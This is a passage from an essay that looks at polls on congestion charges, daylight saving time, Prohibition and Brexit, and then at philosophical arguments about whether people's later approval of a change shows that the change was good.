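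- Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, in mid-January 2017 and in the three days after the inauguration. People were nearly twice as likely to become more positive after the inauguration as to become more negative.

The sample sizes come from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The first study is too small to provide much evidence, and it compared different people. In the second, the smokers may have changed their memories, or they may not have wanted to admit to smoking in places where it was now illegal.

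The third study is the best of them. Laurin had registered the design and analysis in advance and questioned the same people each time. The shift also appeared among people who had wanted another candidate, those who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration and those who said they had learned nothing new. There was little to learn about the presidency in three days. But "nearly twice as likely" means only that about two of every three people whose answers changed moved upwards, perhaps by very little. Any boost also didn't last, since Trump's approval in Gallup's polls had dropped from 45% in January to below 40% by the summer.

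Laurin has made the data public, but nobody seems to have repeated the studies. Laurin argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that polls about a planned policy will overestimate the opposition to it once it is in force. Bergen is a counterexample. So is President Obama's health-care law, although Pacific Standard cites it as a policy that was unpopular until it took effect. Its main provisions began in January 2014, but in most polls, more people disliked it than liked it until early 2017, when Congress tried to repeal it. The change in opinion looks more like loss aversion than rationalization, because people valued the law more when they were about to lose it.

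The 2012 experiments fit part of what happened in Stockholm well. Support fell in 2005, when the charge was likely but many people still hoped to stop it, and rose by 12 points after the referendum settled the matter. The larger rise of 19 points came earlier, during the trial, when everyone knew voters might soon abolish the charge. If people rationalise only what is certain, something else must have caused that rise.

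### New York's toll

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, written when the toll was still due to start in 2021, used Laurin's results to predict that drivers would view the toll at least slightly more favourably once it took effect, regardless of how it affected their journeys.

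Support for the toll appeared to rise between two polls of New York City voters, but the pollster had changed the question. In December 2024, 32% supported the toll and 56% opposed it, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll* (2025). By March, 42% wanted it to stay and 35% wanted it to go. The March question, printed in Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), included Governor Kathy Hochul's view that the toll was working and should remain, and President Trump's view that it was an unfair tax on working commuters and should be eliminated. In a mostly Democratic city, some people will have answered out of opposition to Trump.

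The wording of a poll question can make a large difference. In an early 2025 poll of state voters by the Partnership for New York City, a business group, 59% said Trump should allow the toll to continue, but only 27% said they supported it. Many people were evidently willing to keep a toll they did not like.

Polls with more consistent questions show little movement. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that city voters opposed the toll by 54% to 41% in March, two months after it began. Seven years earlier, the same pollster had found them opposed to the idea by 52% to 42%, according to Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers’ Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018). Support may have dipped and recovered in between, but it had not risen above its 2018 level.

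Siena repeated its new question in May and June 2025. Statewide, support for keeping the toll went from 33% in March to 39% in May and 37% in June, while support for eliminating it rose from 40% to 41% and then 44%. In the suburbs around the city, the share who wanted to eliminate it rose from 48% in March (NY1, 2025) to 58% in June. The suburban samples were small, but they provide no evidence that commuters were coming to support the toll. City voters still leaned towards keeping it.

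*A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap* (Kessler, 2026), written for an advocacy group, says that opinion "almost immediately flipped". In the Siena polls, that is true only of city voters, and the new question may account for much of the change. In the toll's first six months, support did not rise by anything close to the 19 points seen in Stockholm. One possible reason is that the president was trying to abolish the toll, so opponents could still hope to win. In the 2012 experiments, people resisted a restriction when they had that kind of hope.

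### Fears that came to nothing

Learning explains more of this change in opinion than the Stockholm figures on congestion suggest, because people can also learn that a change did not do the harm they feared. When Bergen first put toll booths around its centre in 1986, a newspaper poll found 54% against them and 13% in favour. Within a year 50% were in favour and 36.5% against. A Norwegian researcher attributed this partly to the fact that the queues people had feared at the booths never formed, and partly to visible improvements to the roads.

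Stockholmers had expected crowded trains, jams on the roads around the centre and technical failures. Public transport use rose by only 4 to 5%, the uncharged bypass did not become more congested, and the system worked. People had also found it hard to imagine how they would rearrange their lives, then discovered that they hardly had to. Asking them whether the charge had reduced congestion would not reveal any of this.

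Eliasson accepts that relief of this kind had some effect but doubts it could explain such a large rise among people unaffected by the charge. That doubt is reasonable, though people who never pay a charge can still worry about local shops or crowded buses. In Gothenburg, where researchers asked about costs as well as benefits, status quo bias was still the stronger explanation.

In New York, Trump had said that "businesses will flee". The MTA (2026), the transport authority that receives the toll money, reported that sales tax receipts rose by more than 6% in the first year and that Manhattan had its best year for office leasing in 23 years. Inflation accounts for part of the rise in receipts, and office leasing might have done well without the toll, but businesses did not flee. *Congestion Pricing Had No Impact on Parking Availability* (Colon, 2026) describes a city study which found that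 the toll did not make parking noticeably harder inside or outside the zone. People who had opposed the toll because they feared these effects now had good reason to reconsider.

A single poll can't separate people who came to approve of Stockholm's congestion charge because of what they learned from experience from those who had merely got used to paying it. A shopkeeper who feared for the business in 2005 and still had all the same customers in 2007 had learned that the charge didn't drive them away, but may no longer have remembered being afraid.

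## When did people approve of a change and then reject it?

Stockholmers came to like their congestion charge after living with it, whereas Americans turned against daylight saving time in winter once they had tried it. The government put the clocks forward in January 1974, and much of the country had to get up in the dark.

### Year-round daylight saving time

Daylight saving time sets clocks an hour ahead of standard time, so the sun rises and sets an hour later. In 1973 most of the United States used it from late April to late October. That November, during the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress to extend it through the winter to save energy. Congress passed a law to do this in about five weeks, as a trial that would end in April 1975. It met little opposition because, as the historian David Prerau told National Geographic, it "seemed like a reasonable thing to try". The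 clocks went forward on 6 January 1974, and the sun then rose at around nine in cities such as Detroit and Seattle.

Support fell within weeks. The table gives the main polls, in per cent. The first pair of figures comes from a University of Chicago survey quoted in *Why America's Permanent Daylight Saving Time Experiment Failed* (Kennedy, 2026). The second row comes from the Chicago researchers' own report, *The Impact of the 1973-1974 Oil Embargo on the American Household* (Murray, Minor and colleagues, 1974). The Roper and Harris figures come from a Washington Post article quoted in *The Case Against Year-Round Daylight Saving Time* (Daring Fireball, 2021).

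| Survey | Late 1973 | Early 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, as usually quoted | 79 in favour | 42 in favour (February) |
| Chicago, approve of staying on it all year | 60 | 37 (February), 45 (around early April) |
| Roper, in favour | 73 | 30 (February and March) |
| Harris | 74 in favour | 19 said it had been a good idea, 43 a bad one (March) |

Every survey shows a fall, but the famous drop from 79% to 42% probably exaggerates it. Interviewers asked the December question just after the clocks had gone back, and first reminded people that it now got dark an hour earlier. They don't seem to have repeated that question in February, when they asked how people liked being on daylight saving time. The second row is a fairer comparison and shows a fall of 23 points, although Murray and colleagues estimated its February figure from the answers to that month's question.

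Opinion also recovered as the mornings grew lighter. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Daylight Saving Time Study* (1975) reports a March 1974 poll in which 54% viewed the year-round system positively and 38% negatively. People could like daylight saving time in late March without wanting it back the following January.

By spring, many people had forgotten what they used to think. When the Chicago interviewers asked them whether they had been in favour in December, far fewer said yes than the 79% who had been in favour then. The answers were close to opinion at the time of the interviews.

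In October 1974 President Ford signed a bill that restored standard time from the end of that month until late February. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 16102* (1974), the file sent to Ford, includes a House committee's statement that a majority of the public disliked daylight saving time from November to February. The evidence for this was weaker than it sounds because, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, pollsters asked only the 38% of respondents who had said they disapproved which months they objected to. A majority of that group could be as little as a fifth of the public. Roper did find that most people wanted to go back to changing the clocks, so the committee may still have been right.

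### The fear for schoolchildren

The main objection was that children had to go to school in the dark. In the autumn of 1973, only 7% of people in the Chicago survey named this as a way the change might be bad for the country. By the following spring, 50% did. Newspapers had reported several deaths, and Kennedy notes that cars killed eight children in Florida in the first weeks, compared with two in the same period a year earlier.

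The national figures were much less clear. The Department's first report, which the House committee summarised, found that fewer school-age children died on the roads in January and February 1974 than a year before. Deaths between 6 and 9 in the morning rose in February, but a fall in the early evening offset the rise. Newspapers do not report the accidents that lighter evenings prevent.

Petrol was scarce and speed limits were lower that winter, so these figures don't prove that the dark mornings were safe. Road deaths of all kinds fell by almost 24% in the first three months of the year, which makes a rise in morning deaths more worrying than it would normally be. Parents and schools had also taken precautions. Among households with children, 55% had driven a child to school in January or February, up from 39% the winter before, and many schools had changed their hours. The National Bureau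 of Standards later found more morning deaths among schoolchildren from January to April than in the previous year, but could not put the increase down to the clock change alone.

Most people were judging from what they had heard. Only 19% knew of any local problems with children getting to school safely, but 71% believed that the extra hour of darkness had caused the accidents in the news. The rejection therefore rested partly on a belief about distant events, as the approval had. In late 1973, 40% had named saving electricity as a way the change would help the country, and by spring only 5% did. But the House committee thought the change had saved up to 1% of electricity, equivalent to about 100,000 barrels of oil a day, though only 14,500 barrels of that was oil rather than other energy sources.

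### A lesson that did not last

Support for year-round daylight saving time had fallen once before in the United States. In 1940, when almost no Americans had experienced daylight saving time in winter, 40% favoured having it all year. During the Second World War, when the country did have it all year, support was about 50%, but only about 15% wanted to keep it afterwards. Some of that drop reflects the wording of the wartime questions, which asked about keeping it "as long as the war lasts". Less than thirty years later, a large majority favoured having it all year.

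In 2022 the Senate passed a bill to make daylight saving time permanent, but it stalled in the House. In an October 2025 poll, only 12% of adults favoured changing the clocks twice a year. Asked to choose one permanent time, 56% preferred daylight saving time and 42% standard time (AP-NORC's *Few people support the daylight saving time system*, 2025). The House passed a similar bill by 308 votes to 117 in July 2026 (ABC13 Houston's *House passes bill to 'ditch the switch' and make daylight saving time*, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton, who helped to block it, objected that Congress had repealed the same policy each time "once Americans experienced absurdly late sunrises in the winter" (ABC News' *Senate skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure*, 2026). In late November another senator was still calling for a vote before Christmas (Political Wire's *Renewed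 Push to Make Daylight Savings Time Permanent*, 2026).

Anyone who was an adult in January 1974 was at least 69 in the 2025 poll, so most respondents had no adult memory of the trial. But the people who had lived through it don't stand out as opponents, and the experience seems to have faded even for them. AP-NORC's *Daylight Saving Time vs Standard Time*, a 2019 poll, found that 38% of people aged 45 and over wanted permanent daylight saving time, compared with 22% of younger people. Many of the older group had been children in 1974, and perhaps minded the dark less than their parents did.

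### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920. Legislatures in 46 of the 48 states ratified it. In 1933, states held votes to choose delegates who would decide on repeal. About 73% of some 21 million voters backed it, and Prohibition ended that December.

It is hard to say how many of those voters had once supported Prohibition. There were no national polls in 1919, and the public never voted directly on the amendment. Some states had held their own referendums. In Michigan, about 55% of voters chose state prohibition in 1916, and about three quarters chose repeal in 1933. But the 1916 voters were all men, and more than a third of adults in 1933 had been too young to vote in 1919. I estimate from the census that more than half of voting-age adults nationwide in 1933 could not have voted when the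 states ratified Prohibition, because of their age or sex.

The magazine *Literary Digest* posted ballots to millions of people during these years. Its results seem to show a sudden collapse in support, but the choices changed:

| Year | Enforce the law | Allow light wine and beer | Repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 39% | 41% | 21% |
| 1930 | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| 1932 | 26% | not offered | 74% |

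Support for repealing Prohibition rose 34 points between 1930 and 1932, mostly because the ballot no longer had a separate option for people who wanted to allow wine and beer. Support for the law as it stood fell by only about 13 points in ten years. The *Literary Digest* drew its names largely from lists of telephone subscribers and car owners, so these figures don't reliably show what poorer Americans thought.

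Some prominent supporters of Prohibition changed their minds. Pauline Sabin, a leading Republican, explained in a 1928 article why she had turned against it, and the next year founded a women's organisation for repeal that later claimed over a million members. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a lifelong teetotaller whose family had funded the campaign for Prohibition, called for repeal in 1932. He had hoped Prohibition would reduce drinking but concluded that it had instead spread contempt for the law. His values had stayed the same, since he thought no better of alcohol than before, but he had changed his belief about what the law would achieve.

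The economist Camilo García-Jimeno (2016) tested whether this kind of learning could explain the wider reversal, using records of crime and policing in American cities. In his model, people's support for Prohibition depends on their moral views about alcohol and on how much crime they think enforcement causes. They revise their beliefs about crime as they see what happens. The model fits the differences between cities well, and attributes a rise of about 15% in the homicide rate to enforcement. But it assumes that people learn from crime, so a good fit can't rule out other causes, such as the Depression, which made the jobs and tax revenue from legal brewing much more attractive.

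### Britain's vote to leave the European Union

In June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. That August, YouGov found that 46% of the public thought the vote had been right and 42% thought it had been wrong. By January 2025, five years after Britain left, 30% thought it had been right and 55% thought it had been wrong.

Most people who say "wrong" never supported leaving, although their answer is often called regret. In the 2025 poll, 66% of people who had voted Leave still thought the decision was right, 18% thought it was wrong and the rest were unsure. If about three in ten adults in 2025 had voted Leave, about one adult in twenty had voted Leave and later decided it was wrong.

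The same figures can be used to roughly divide up the 16-point fall in the share saying "right". A third of Leave voters no longer said so, which would account for about ten points, but two or three of those should be subtracted because some Leave voters already had doubts in August 2016. Changed minds therefore explain about half of the fall. The rest came from people who hadn't voted and from a changing electorate, as older voters, who had mostly chosen Leave, died and younger people, who were strongly against it, reached voting age. Among people aged 18 to 24 in 2025, who had all been too young to vote in the referendum, 75% called the decision wrong. Peter Kellner, a former president of YouGov, calculated in 2018 that deaths and new voters alone would eliminate the Leave majority by early 2019.

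Leave voters have had less evidence to learn from than the parents of 1974 had. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, expects leaving the EU to make the economy about 4% less productive in the long run than staying would have. No household can see that loss directly, and the pandemic began within weeks of Britain's departure. Some people also voted Leave so that Parliament would make Britain's laws, and they may have thought a smaller economy was acceptable in return.

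### Predicting one's own verdict

When people approve of a change in advance, they are partly predicting how they will feel about it, and psychologists have found several regular errors in such predictions. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after a university gave or refused them a permanent post. They expected to be about two and a half points happier on a seven-point scale if they got the post than if they were refused. Among academics who had been through the decision in recent years, the difference was about half a point. People adapt to disappointment better than they expect, which may be one reason many feared changes turn out to be bearable.

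This error can't explain why people felt worse about the change in the winter of 1974 than they had expected, but a related one, which psychologists call focalism, fits better. People imagining a future event tend to concentrate on the event and forget what else will be going on. In the autumn of 1973, 58% of the Chicago sample said there was nothing they would dislike about year-round daylight saving time, but by spring 2% said so. They had known that a later sunset meant a later sunrise, but had evidently been thinking about the evenings.

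People also assume that they will want later what they want now. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even if they would get it just after eating. The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call this assumption projection bias. It may have inflated the 79%, since people gave that answer during the darkest evenings of the year.

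A forecast can also fail because the forecaster's values change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. The 30-year-olds, for instance, predicted less change than the 40-year-olds reported, and the same pattern held at every age. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion", because people seemed to think they had just become the person they would always be.

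One weakness of the comparison is that the older group may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this for personality against a survey that had tested the same people twice, about ten years apart, and found that real change was close to what people remembered. They had no such check for values, which matter most here.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a deeper objection. Suppose everyone's attachment to tradition will shift by one point over ten years, up for half of them and down for the other half, and nobody knows which half they are in. Each person's best single guess is no change. Ten years later, they will all correctly report a change of one point, so the study would record an illusion even though nobody reasoned badly. But Ellenberg's argument doesn't show that people predict their own values well, because everyone in this example is still wrong by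 one point.

### When can experience overturn approval?

In 1974 the harms of the change appeared in the first week, and people could compare that winter with the last one. The law was also due to expire, so reversing it took only one short bill. Prohibition's harms took longer to appear, though most adults in 1933 could remember legal bars. Repeal was also much harder, since it needed two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states, and it took almost fourteen years. In Britain, public opinion has turned against leaving the European Union, but the policy hasn't changed. Voters remember life as members, but Britain can't rejoin unless every member state agrees.

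These three cases were chosen because opinion turned, so they can't show how often it does. Quick and visible effects, a remembered alternative and a referendum give people a fair chance to find out whether they were wrong, but they don't make people reject a change. Stockholm's charge met all these conditions, and people voted to keep it. When a change lacks them, the absence of a revolt is much weaker evidence that people are content. For example, by the time anyone could add up what cars had done to city streets, most people had never known any other kind of street.

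David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can change a technology cheaply early in its life but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. In the 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

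That is too strong as a general rule. Yandell Henderson foresaw the harm from leaded petrol in 1925, when banning it would have been cheap, and the government let the industry go ahead. Early knowledge is often available but disputed, and the people who dispute it may have money at stake. The second half of the dilemma has better support, since getting most of the lead out of American petrol took another half century.

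Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes show up early and are easy to undo. The daylight saving law of 1973 came close to this. It had an end date, and it required a report to Congress within six months. Keeping a change reversible can discourage investment, because few companies will build a railway or a power station under a licence that may lapse in two years. Some changes, such as the extinction of a species, can't have a trial period, and nobody could reverse them if public approval fell from 79% to 42% in two months.

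## Does later approval show that a change was good?

Politicians sometimes defend an unpopular measure by predicting that people will be glad of it later. James Callaghan came close to this in 1969, when he asked the Commons to lead public opinion on hanging instead of following it. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. If we make this change, people will later be glad we did.
2. They will have good reason to be glad, and false information will not have misled them.
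3. If people will one day reasonably prefer that something had happened, and will be at least as well placed to judge as we are, then we should prefer it now.
4. Therefore we should make the change.

People also use the argument in reverse, concluding that a change was right because it is popular now. Polls can support the first premise, and checking what people know can support the second. The third needs a philosophical defence, because it assumes that preferences people will hold later can guide what we do today.

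### Reasonable gladness about a bad choice

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where the reasoning works. She is deciding one evening whether to watch a film or work on an unfinished paper. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, which needn't involve feeling happy.

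The reasoning obviously fails for a drug that makes people harm themselves while feeling pleased to have taken it, but the second premise already excludes that case. Harman's main examples are harder because nobody in them is deceived or confused:

- A fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. If she does, she will love the child and won't wish that she had waited.
- The parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether to refuse a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech. If they refuse, deafness will shape his character and friendships. They will love the person he becomes, and he will probably be glad of their choice too.

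Harman thinks these later preferences would be entirely reasonable. She also thinks that the girl should wait and that the parents should choose the implant.

Premise 3 looks plausible because something similar seems to hold for beliefs. If you know that better evidence will convince you tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, you should already believe it today, since both beliefs are about the same fact. But preferences can depend on things that change, such as whom we love. The mother will love her child and so prefer that the child exists, but at fourteen she has no child to love. Her later preference will be reasonable even if she has learned nothing to suggest that early motherhood was the better choice.

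Harman rejects a simpler explanation of the girl's mistake, which is that she would be glad either way because she would love a child born later just as much. Her reasoning would then support both conceiving now and waiting, so something must be wrong with it. But people who expect to be glad either way often conclude that both choices are fine, and for this girl they aren't.

Choosing whatever would make someone gladdest doesn't work either. Harman imagines Mary, who can barely support her four children. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet once that child existed, Mary would find the thought of life without it unbearable. If she stopped at four, she would be glad too, but only mildly, as people are about a prudent decision.

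Harman writes about private choices, but people also grow attached to the results of public ones. Someone who raised a family in a suburb may love the street and the neighbours, and may reasonably be glad that developers built it. Their attachment is weak evidence about whether developers should build another suburb on the next farm.

Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually a good reason to make it, unless we know of something that undermines that reason, such as love for a person the choice will create. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, is more doubtful, and argues that a prediction of gladness means little until we compare it with how we would feel about the alternative. A writer who works on a paper instead of seeing an old friend may be glad the next day, but might have been just as glad after seeing the friend. Howard gives weight to later gladness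 if the person would also have regretted the opposite choice.

Howard also rejects Harman's assumption that being deaf is worse than hearing, as do many deaf people. The case of the fourteen-year-old refutes premise 3 as a general rule whether or not Harman is right about deafness.

### Wanting only what is available

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People form an *adaptive preference* when they adjust their wishes to what is available. In the cases that worry Elster, they don't notice themselves doing it. A Stoic who deliberately learns to want less is different, because he has chosen to change. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that the fox's preference is suspect because its cause is hidden, and people can't decide for themselves about an influence they are unaware of.

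Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who thinks a good policy is one that satisfies people's wants. On that view, if the fox no longer wants the grapes, he loses nothing when someone keeps them from him. And if people adapted to everything, every policy would satisfy them equally well, so their approval couldn't help us choose. But Elster thinks the fox would still have been better off with the grapes.

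Elster's main historical example is the Industrial Revolution. In both 1750 and 1850, a majority of people might have preferred the life of their own time. The political philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, objected that hardly anyone was alive at both dates and that it is unclear what people would be comparing. A man in 1850 might say he would find an earlier villager's life hard, but that it would probably have been all right if he had grown up with it.

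Barry also doubted that adapting is irrational. People in 1850 had more taste for knick-knacks and less for poaching than people in 1750, and he saw nothing wrong with that. The fox, by contrast, is irrational because he deceives himself about the grapes. This is a fair defence of the people of 1850, but it doesn't make their approval good evidence that the change was good. If people come to like whatever they can get, they might also have approved of a much worse 1850.

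The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum write about people who seem content while lacking things they badly need. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes a level of subjective wellbeing "higher than the objective circumstances warrant", a broader idea than Elster's. Sen cites a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen did not believe the widows were so much healthier, and thought they had learned not to complain.

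Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable clean water. They had apparently not protested until a government programme taught them about their health and their rights, after which they became much less content. They may have been content earlier because they were resigned to their conditions, or simply because they did not know that anything was wrong. In either case, they changed their own view once they had more information.

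People can also use theories of adaptive preference as an excuse for ignoring what others say about their own lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to the assumption that disabled people who say they are happy with their lives must be making the best of a misfortune. In a prejudiced society, someone could dismiss the contentment of gay people in the same way. Uma Narayan, another philosopher, wrote about veiled women in a Sufi community in Delhi whom the sociologist Patricia Jeffery had interviewed. The women knew that veiling made them less comfortable and less free, but also that it brought them respect, so they were neither fooled into it nor simply forced to do it.

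*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and should be judged by how the people who hold them appraise them. This test avoids condescension, but it is weak when people have adapted without noticing, because the same process may have shaped their appraisal.

Howard looks for a test that the people involved could accept. He uses the journalist A. J. Liebling's story about an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown said on French television that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. Howard thinks that even a father who believed clowning was the best life could see that broken legs would rule out most other lives, and that he therefore couldn't tell whether his son was really glad or was making the best of what remained.

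Howard thinks the mother of a deaf baby is in a different position, because she can reasonably deny that refusing an implant would close off worthwhile lives in this way. The test lets someone question a person's contentment without claiming to know which life is best. The test doesn't settle the argument about implants, since Harman thinks being deaf does limit a life in important ways.

### People who exist because of the change

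Some people approve of a change without having adapted to anything, because they wouldn't exist if it hadn't happened. Derek Parfit made this problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month or more later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of his readers could truthfully say that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

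Parfit called the resulting puzzle the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a country uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves its descendants much poorer, though still with lives worth living. If it had conserved the resources, different people would have been born. The poor descendants can't complain that the policy made them worse off, since without it they would never have lived. Most of us still think the policy was wrong. He concluded that we need a way of comparing outcomes that doesn't require any particular person to be worse off.

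Polls can't make this comparison, because pollsters can only question people who exist. Nearly everyone Pew asked in 1999 approved of the automobile, but Pew could not interview the people who would have been born in an America without cars. Those people might have been just as pleased with their own world.

In *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his book, R. Jay Wallace (2016) argues that if we are attached to someone, we are committed to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist. Affirming an event means preferring, on the whole, that it happened as it did. A young mother who loves her child must therefore affirm her decision to conceive, though her inability to regret it doesn't make the decision right.

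The same reasoning applies to events that nobody in the family chose. If a couple met as refugees, a grandchild who is glad to be alive seems committed to affirming the war that displaced them. Wallace thinks that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming past atrocities. He also applies the idea to expensive pursuits, which exist only because of unjust social conditions. He calls his conclusion a modest form of nihilism.

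Love may not commit us to so much. The grandchild might love the family and still prefer, on the whole, that the war had never happened, while accepting that this would have meant never being born. People certainly talk as if they can hold such preferences. Most Americans, for example, regret the invention of nuclear weapons. The bomb affected when millions of soldiers went home in 1945, and so which children they had. Survey respondents whose births depended on that could still condemn the bomb.

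Perhaps they had never noticed the connection, or perhaps they were judging what was good for the world without considering themselves. If people can judge this way, their answers are more useful than Wallace's argument suggests, but that depends on what the pollster asks. People asked "Are you glad it happened?" may think about their own families. They can set their families aside more easily when asked "Did it make life better or worse for most people?"

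### Experiences that change the judge

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say that their new life is marvellous and that you can't understand it until you try it. You can't tell whether they have discovered something good or only acquired a vampire's tastes.

Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. She argues that people can't know what being a parent is like until they become one, and that becoming one also changes what they care about. They therefore can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would value most, because they don't know what to imagine and it is unclear whether to use their present values or their future ones. Paul suggests they ask instead whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they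 would become.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that pregnancy and parenthood are not impossible to imagine in this way. Even if they were, she argues, a woman could still decide rationally by relying on what parents say about the value of the experience. Harman then considers the objection, based on her own earlier work, that parents are glad their particular children exist and may wrongly take this as proof that having children was the better choice.

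One remedy is to ask parents about specifics such as sleep, money and friendships. Love for their child influences these answers less than it influences whether they are glad to be parents. Similarly, people who have lived through a public change are the best witnesses to what it is like, but we needn't accept their conclusion about whether it was worth it.

In an example from Harman's 2009 paper, the later gladness comes from a change of values rather than from love for a new person. Someone who likes challenging authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Serving would make this person tougher and more respectful of authority, and they would come to value those traits. Harman thinks this predicted approval is no argument for joining. A government could win the same kind of approval from a whole generation by teaching them to obey as children.

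### Can people consent afterwards?

Some philosophers have argued that later approval can justify overriding people's wishes for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see that they were wise. Many adults, for example, are grateful for piano lessons they once hated. But Howard points out that a grown child can welcome an outcome without endorsing the decision. If a parent gambles a small college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child can enjoy the money and still think the parent was reckless.

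Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, separates consent from gratitude more sharply. Suppose a gang knocks a traveller unconscious, and he misses a plane that later explodes. He is glad to have missed it, but he may still want the gang prosecuted. Chwang thinks consenting afterwards means not minding what someone did and giving up any claim to compensation. People can consent in this way even if they wish the act had never happened.

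On this account, most of the polls in earlier sections did not measure consent. A person who tells Pew that the car was a change for the better can still complain that the car industry took over the streets unfairly.

Chwang argues that consent given afterwards can have the same moral force as consent given beforehand. Critics reply that this would let people produce the consent they need. Howard discusses an example from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock treatment that will replace one of the patient's philosophical beliefs with another. The patient may sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment afterwards, but Rawls thinks this doesn't affect whether the psychiatrist may go ahead.

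Chwang replies that brainwashing also invalidates consent given in advance, yet nobody concludes that advance consent is worthless. Whether consent is valid depends on whether the person's own reasoning produced it. Chwang admits that he has not worked out which causes of consent are acceptable. This is a serious gap because a good education, like indoctrination, shapes the values by which children later judge it, and we need a way to tell the two apart.

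Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues that later consent does not justify what was done to a person, even where nobody has tampered with the person's mind. A surgeon repairing a patient's broken nose also reshapes it for appearance, although the patient has clearly refused this. The patient wakes up and loves the result. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him, and would have even if the patient had been angry at first and stopped minding only years later. This seems right, because the patient was entitled to refuse the reshaping even though his delight is evidence that it improved his nose.

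Chwang can point to cases where stepping in does seem right. John Stuart Mill thought that a passer-by may seize someone about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Chwang explains this by the consent the person would give afterwards. Mill's simpler explanation was that the person doesn't want to fall into the river. The rescue serves a wish he already has, so we can justify it without predicting how he will feel later. It is much harder to justify an intervention that people will approve of only because it has changed what they want.

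Sun's argument is about people's control over their own bodies. Legislation is different because voters give a parliament authority to decide many things that individual citizens oppose. Half of Britons opposed the death penalty by 2022, but the MPs who abolished it in the 1960s did not need that later support to make their vote legitimate, and it would not have given them any authority they lacked.

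### How much is an endorsement worth?

People may endorse a bad change because they love what came of it, have lowered their expectations, owe their lives to it, have taken on new values or are rationalising. The more often this happens, the weaker endorsement is as evidence that a change was good. As an invented example, suppose there are 200 changes, half of them good and half bad, and people later endorse 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones.

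| | Later endorsed | Later rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bad changes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All changes | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Before hearing what people think, we would give each of these changes a 50% chance of being good. People endorse 170 of them, and 90 of those are good, so learning that they endorse a change raises the chance only to 90/170, or 53%. If we had good reason to give a particular change a 10% chance, learning that people endorse it would raise that to about 11%.

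Endorsement is weak evidence that a change was good if people endorse 90% of good changes and 80% of bad ones, because its strength as evidence depends on the ratio of those rates. If they endorsed only 20% of bad changes, endorsement would raise the chance that a change was good from 50% to 82%.

Repeating the poll doesn't help much either, because whatever leads people to endorse a bad change in one poll will probably lead them to do so in the next. If ten polls were independent, ten endorsements would raise the chance that the change was good to about 76%.

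Rejection is more informative than approval in this example. Only 10 of the 30 rejected changes are good, so learning that a change was rejected lowers the chance that it is good from 50% to 33%. If people tend to accept whatever happens, we should pay attention when they don't, as with nuclear weapons. Rejection can still be mistaken. In 1974 many Americans turned against dark winter mornings partly because of an apparent rise in children's deaths that national figures did not clearly confirm.

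Nobody knows the real percentages, because working them out would require a list of good and bad changes drawn up without using anyone's later approval. We can still say what would make people less likely to endorse a bad change.

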